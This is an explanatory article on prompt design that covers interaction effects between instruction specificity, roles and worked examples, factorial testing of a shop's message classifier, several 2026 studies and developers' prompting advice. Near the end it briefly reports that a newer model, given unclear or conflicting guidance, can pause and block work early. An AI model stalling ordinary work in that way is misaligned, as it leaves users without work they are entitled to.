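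## Changing instruction, role and examples together

Most experiments on prompts change one part and keep the rest fixed, so their results may depend on the parts they didn't change. For example, adding the role "You are an experienced customer service manager" could improve a vague command to sort messages, because it hints at what the labels are for, but it could do nothing if the command already lists the categories. Four worked examples could help if the prompt leaves out the answer format but add nothing if it already asks for the category name only.

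### When gains do not add up

Two changes have an interaction effect when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Here is a hypothetical case for the message sorter, with invented accuracies:

| | No examples | Four examples | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Specific instruction | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Gain from specificity | 20 points | 4 points | |

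If the gains of 20 and 18 points added up, the prompt with both changes would score 98%. It scores 82%, so

interaction = 82 − (60 + 20 + 18) = −16 points

An interaction is negative when the combined changes achieve less than the sum of their separate gains, and positive when they achieve more. The interaction here is negative probably because the specific instruction and the examples both convey the categories, the format and the refund rule, so they fix some of the same errors.

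Some shortfall is unavoidable because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so comparing error rates is fairer. The specific instruction alone halves the errors, from 40% to 20%, and the examples alone cut them by 45%, to 22%. If each made the same proportional cut when the two were combined, 11% of answers would still be wrong (40 × 0.5 × 0.55), for an accuracy of 89%. The actual accuracy of 82% is well below that too.

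The same numbers can mislead someone who is shortening a prompt. Removing only the examples from the full prompt lowers the score by 2 points, and removing only the specific wording lowers it by 4. Someone who concluded that neither matters much and deleted both would end up with a score of 60%. It is safer to delete one, then test removing the other from the shortened prompt.

### A factorial test for the message sorter

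A factorial experiment tests every combination of the options. The shop could use these:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Vague, specific |
| Role | None, customer service manager |
| Worked examples | 0, 1, 4, 16 |

That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 conditions. Eight of them include the role, so comparing them with the other eight gives the role's average effect. The same answers can also be used to measure the effects of specificity and examples, and to check whether the role helps only with the vague instruction.

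The shop would write four versions of each command, four role sentences and four sets of examples. In the one-example condition, each set can show a different category so that the result doesn't depend on one label. Every set of 4 or 16 examples should include a refund request for a broken item. Otherwise, a gain from 16 examples might come from a single example that happened to show the refund rule.

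With three runs of each prompt on 200 messages, the test needs 16 × 4 × 3 × 200 = 38,400 answers. Testing only 0 and 4 examples would halve that.

Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. An average effect is the mean of two differences, such as the gain from examples under each instruction, while the interaction is one difference minus the other. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so measuring it as precisely takes about four times as many messages. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), in which language models simulate people's answers, increased its sample from 829 to 6,632 simulated people because the smaller one gave an ambiguous interaction. Two versions of the simulation that differed by one sentence then gave interactions in opposite directions, which is another reason to use several wordings.

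Testing a balanced selection of the combinations requires fewer tests than covering them all. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five changes to the design of small language models, tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The drawback is aliasing, where researchers cannot distinguish some effects from others using only the selected combinations.

Suppose the shop tests only four prompts, and the role has no effect at all. The accuracies then come straight from the hypothetical case:

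| Instruction | Role | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | No | 4 | 78% |
| Specific | No | 0 | 80% |
| Vague | Yes | 0 | 60% |
| Specific | Yes | 4 | 82% |

The interaction between the instruction and the examples, rather than the role itself, explains why prompts with a role average 71% and those without average 79%. When the choices probably overlap, as they do here, testing every combination is worth the extra effort.

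The best of 16 scores is probably partly due to luck, so staff should label a second batch of messages and keep it out of the experiment. The shop can use that batch once, to compare the top-scoring prompt with the simplest prompt that scored nearly as well. Neither batch should include messages used as worked examples.

The result applies to one model. OpenAI advises developers to tie an application to a dated version of a model and to build tests to run when they upgrade. An update can change the model's default behavior, and therefore how the instruction, role and examples affect one another. For example, a new model that returns only the category name without being told to may no longer need examples. Rerunning the final comparison would reveal this only if it also included versions of the chosen prompt without its examples and without its role.

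### Studies that changed several things at once

There is little factorial evidence on these choices. Three studies from 2026 varied related parts of a prompt on the same tasks, but none crossed specificity, role and number of examples, and none was about medicine or law.

The most complete design is in a coding study, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026), which tested five OpenAI models on the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with far more tests per problem. Its 27 prompts covered every combination of output format (none required, JSON or XML), role (none, a developer or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience) and urgency (none, a request for care, or an emergency that puts jobs at risk). A required format is one kind of specificity, but the prompts contained no worked examples.

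Testing a prompt change on its own can give misleading results. Adding only a request for JSON to the bare prompt raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 5.5 points, from 73.8% to 79.3%. But averaged over all roles and levels of urgency, prompts that asked for JSON scored 75.4%, 2.7 points lower than the 78.1% for prompts with no required format.

Jadhav and colleagues also added up the separate gains from a format, a role and urgency, and compared the total with the accuracy of prompts that included all three. The table averages the eight combinations of all three.

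| Model | Bare prompt | Predicted with all three | Actual with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 88.7% | 84.5% |

They describe the shortfall as degradation, but on average both models did better with all three additions than with the bare prompt. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, when GPT-4o mini was told to use JSON, act as a senior developer and be careful. It solved 73.2% of the problems, only one fewer than with the bare prompt. Most of the shortfall therefore looks like overlapping gains, as in the hypothetical case. The evidence that the additions harm each other is weaker. The 73.2% was below the 79.3% for JSON alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

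The overlap may have occurred because the bare prompt contained only the unfinished function, so any addition might have helped by clarifying the task. The reasoning model o3-mini fits this explanation, since it scored 59.8% with the bare prompt and between 77% and 92% with the other prompts. Jadhav and colleagues instead attribute o3-mini's pattern to its hidden reasoning, and they left it out of the interaction analysis.

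Chance could also have enlarged the shortfall, because every prediction uses the same bare score:

prediction = format alone + role alone + urgency alone − 2 × bare prompt

If the bare score were 3 points too low by chance, all the predictions would be 6 points too high. GPT-4o mini scored below the predictions in all eight combinations, but these shortfalls are weaker evidence than eight independent results because they share that possible error. Each prompt also got only one response per problem.

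The newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini scored an average of 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than predicted. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that training in following instructions protected these models. Both also scored between 87% and 90% with the bare prompt, which left less room for separate gains that could overlap. The role changed average accuracy by no more than 1.7 points in each of the four non-reasoning models, consistent with other tests of roles on questions with checkable answers.

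*TransMode-LLM* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) tested worked examples and added detail on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o4-mini. The models were given short descriptions based on travel survey records and asked whether each traveller went by car, on foot, by bus or by another means. Five worked examples improved o3-mini's accuracy by up to 42.9%. Adding definitions of the means of transport and a three-step decision process improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.27% to 12.5%, but did not reliably help the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. These percentages appear to be relative, so a rise from 44% to 45% would count as a 2.27% improvement.

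The value of added detail thus depended on the model, which is an interaction. The examples may have helped so much because instructions cannot easily convey how often people in one region take the bus. But Zhang and Xu assessed the effects of examples and added detail separately, so their main results don't show whether the five examples would still help as much if the prompt also included the definitions.

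Kossen and colleagues found a clearer interaction in their 2023 experiments with reversed labels. Explaining the reversal stopped helping once the prompt contained many examples.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared three prompts on seven open reasoning models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. One prompt had no examples, one added an instruction to reason step by step, and one added the instruction and worked solutions. They tested each model with each prompt on four benchmarks, for a total of 84 conditions of 238 questions each. No prompt had examples without the instruction to reason, so the design cannot separate the effect of the examples from their interaction with that instruction.

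Changing the instruction, role and examples together can show whether the best prompt depends on the model and the task, and in tests of Gemma 4 models it did. Gemma 4 26B had the highest overall score, 0.776, without examples or an instruction to reason. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B came close, at 0.758, with worked solutions. On TruthfulQA, however, the 26B model did best with worked solutions, scoring 69.8% in a larger test of 500 questions.

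Manik and Wang also found that the correct answer to all 500 TruthfulQA questions was originally option A, so any prompt that made a model favour A would have looked excellent. After they shuffled the options, always answering A would have scored 23.8%. They balanced the answers in the worked examples too, so the examples would not favour one letter.

### What the developers recommend

The leading developers publish advice on all these choices. The table summarises their guidance for current Claude and GPT models, and Google's general guide to Gemini as it stood in June 2026.

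| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | State the format and constraints, and explain the reasons | State the outcome, the conventions and which decisions need the user | Give clear and specific instructions |
| Role | Use one to focus behaviour and tone | Start with the assistant's purpose and style | No advice on expert roles |
| Examples | Add a few that are relevant and varied | Keep those that encode a requirement or fix a measured error | Always include some, but not too many |

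The companies agree most on specificity. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will also confuse the model. Experiments support stating requirements and necessary facts, because models often miss rules that apply only to particular cases and cannot recover facts that the prompt leaves out.

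Dictating every step has less support. Anthropic advises that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a hand-written plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that prompts written for older models often specify too much of the process, which can add noise or make answers mechanical. Neither company publishes an experiment that removes only the steps from a prompt and keeps the facts, so this advice is based on their experience.

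OpenAI and Anthropic both report that shorter prompts worked well in their own tests. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, leaner system prompts improved scores on a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026).

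These results agree with the experiments in which a prompt with fewer requirements did at least as well. But the companies changed several things at once, including repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so the published figures do not show which deletions helped. A coding agent's long system prompt also has more to cut than a four-line command for sorting messages. OpenAI calls its ranges directional, and recommends removing one group of instructions or examples at a time and rerunning the same tests.

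The advice on roles is more modest than the popularity of expert prompts suggests. Anthropic recommends using a role to set behaviour and tone and does not promise more correct answers, which fits the evidence well. It claims that even one sentence makes a difference but gives no measurements. OpenAI's general guide puts the assistant's identity at the top of the developer message, but its GPT-6.2 guide gives no advice on expert roles. For Google's models, Schmid, in *Gemini 3 Prompting*, recommends putting roles in the system instruction or at the very top of the prompt, but this recommendation does not cover whether to use a role.

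OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide also points out that labels such as "friendly" are ambiguous, and suggests describing the desired writing instead, for example by saying when to acknowledge a problem.

Advice differs most on examples, even within one company. Google recommends always including them and adds that clear enough examples can replace the instructions. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says to always pair examples with clear instructions, because a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. Google Cloud's advice is safer, since a set of examples can fit several rules. Google's advice to always include examples is also too strong for tasks that a model already does well without them.

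Anthropic has softened its advice on examples. In June 2026, it recommended three to five and said that they "can dramatically improve" accuracy and consistency. Its current guide gives no number and drops the word "dramatically", but still says that a few good examples improve accuracy and consistency. In July, Anthropic reported that examples of how to use tools had started to limit what its newest models tried. OpenAI's rule of keeping examples that encode a requirement or fix a measured error is closest to what the experiments support.

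OpenAI's sample prompt for labelling product reviews combines a one-sentence role, an instruction to answer with one of three labels, and one example of each label. It is a sensible template for a shop, but OpenAI does not report how well it works without the role or the examples.

Carelessly combining the instruction, role and examples may cause more problems with newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to unclear or conflicting guidance, which can make it pause and block work early. If the shop's instruction assigns broken goods to "fault" but an old example labels a broken toaster "billing", the shop should correct the example before testing anything else.
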